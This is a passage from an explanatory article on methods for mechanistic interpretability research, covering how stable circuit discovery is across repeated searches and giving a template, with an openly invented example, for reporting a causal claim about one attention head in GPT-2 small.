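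The two studies don't conflict. Both found that repeated searches return different edges, and Méloux and colleagues note that this doesn't prove that a model has several valid explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether one search's circuit works on another's data, which they did not. The search methods also differ in quality. On the copying task, ACDC's circuits scored 88% to 96% in the four larger models, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size scored only 2% to 15%. Some of the instability that Méloux and colleagues measured may therefore come from circuits that explain little of the model's behaviour. Both studies undermine the claim that a particular list of edges is "the circuit", but a claim about the role of the shared components can still hold.

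### Measuring stability

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat a search on at least 100 bootstrap datasets, then report the average Jaccard index and how much the circuit error varies. They tentatively suggest an index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only one of their eight combinations of model and task meets this standard in the bootstrap test. They also recommend varying the strength of the intervention. Changing the strength changes the estimand, so a different circuit at a different strength isn't necessarily a sign of noise.

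The 0.8 threshold is of limited use by itself. On the copying task, the overlap between circuits from repeated searches fell below it in all five Pythia models, even though the circuits usually worked on one another's inputs. High overlap could also mean that a biased method makes the same mistake every time. Researchers should report overlap with accuracy on data from other searches.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running at least three searches, or five for models with a billion or more parameters, and keeping the edges that most of them find. It also recommends testing only the selected edges. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of a selected component. On the copying task, doing this raised the accuracy of the fully shared edges by 22 to 85 percentage points. The extra connections can make even an incomplete circuit appear to work everywhere.

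### A template for one causal claim

Asiaee's reporting checklist includes the population of inputs, the distribution of interventions, the score, a confidence sequence and any correction for multiple comparisons. The template below adds controls and replication. The example is invented and concerns one attention head, H, in GPT-2 small.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | Indirect-object prompts with new names in 15 stated sentence templates |
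| Intervention | Mean ablation of head H at the last token, with averages from prompts that use three different names |
| Outcome | Whether the model gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one |
| Effect with interval | Accuracy falls by 12 percentage points on 2,000 test prompts (95% interval 5 to 19, corrected for five tests) |
| Candidates searched | All 144 heads on 1,000 separate prompts, with one ablation method and one outcome; five heads went on to the test |
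| Controls | Ablating matched heads lowers accuracy by at most 2 points; resample ablation of H lowers it by 10; loss on unrelated text rises by 0.01 |
| Replication | The fall is 9 points in five new templates; no test in another model |

The interval uses Hoeffding's formula for a difference that can range from −1 to 1 on each prompt, with the 5% error divided among the five heads. It assumes that the researcher fixed the number of test prompts in advance.

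These entries support the claim "Ablating head H lowers accuracy on this task by about 12 percentage points". To claim that H carries the right name, the researcher would need to replace the ablation with swaps that test this hypothesis, and list the assumptions that Lin and Liu ask for. For a circuit, the replication entry should also give the number of repeated searches, how much their results overlap, and each circuit's accuracy on the others' test data.
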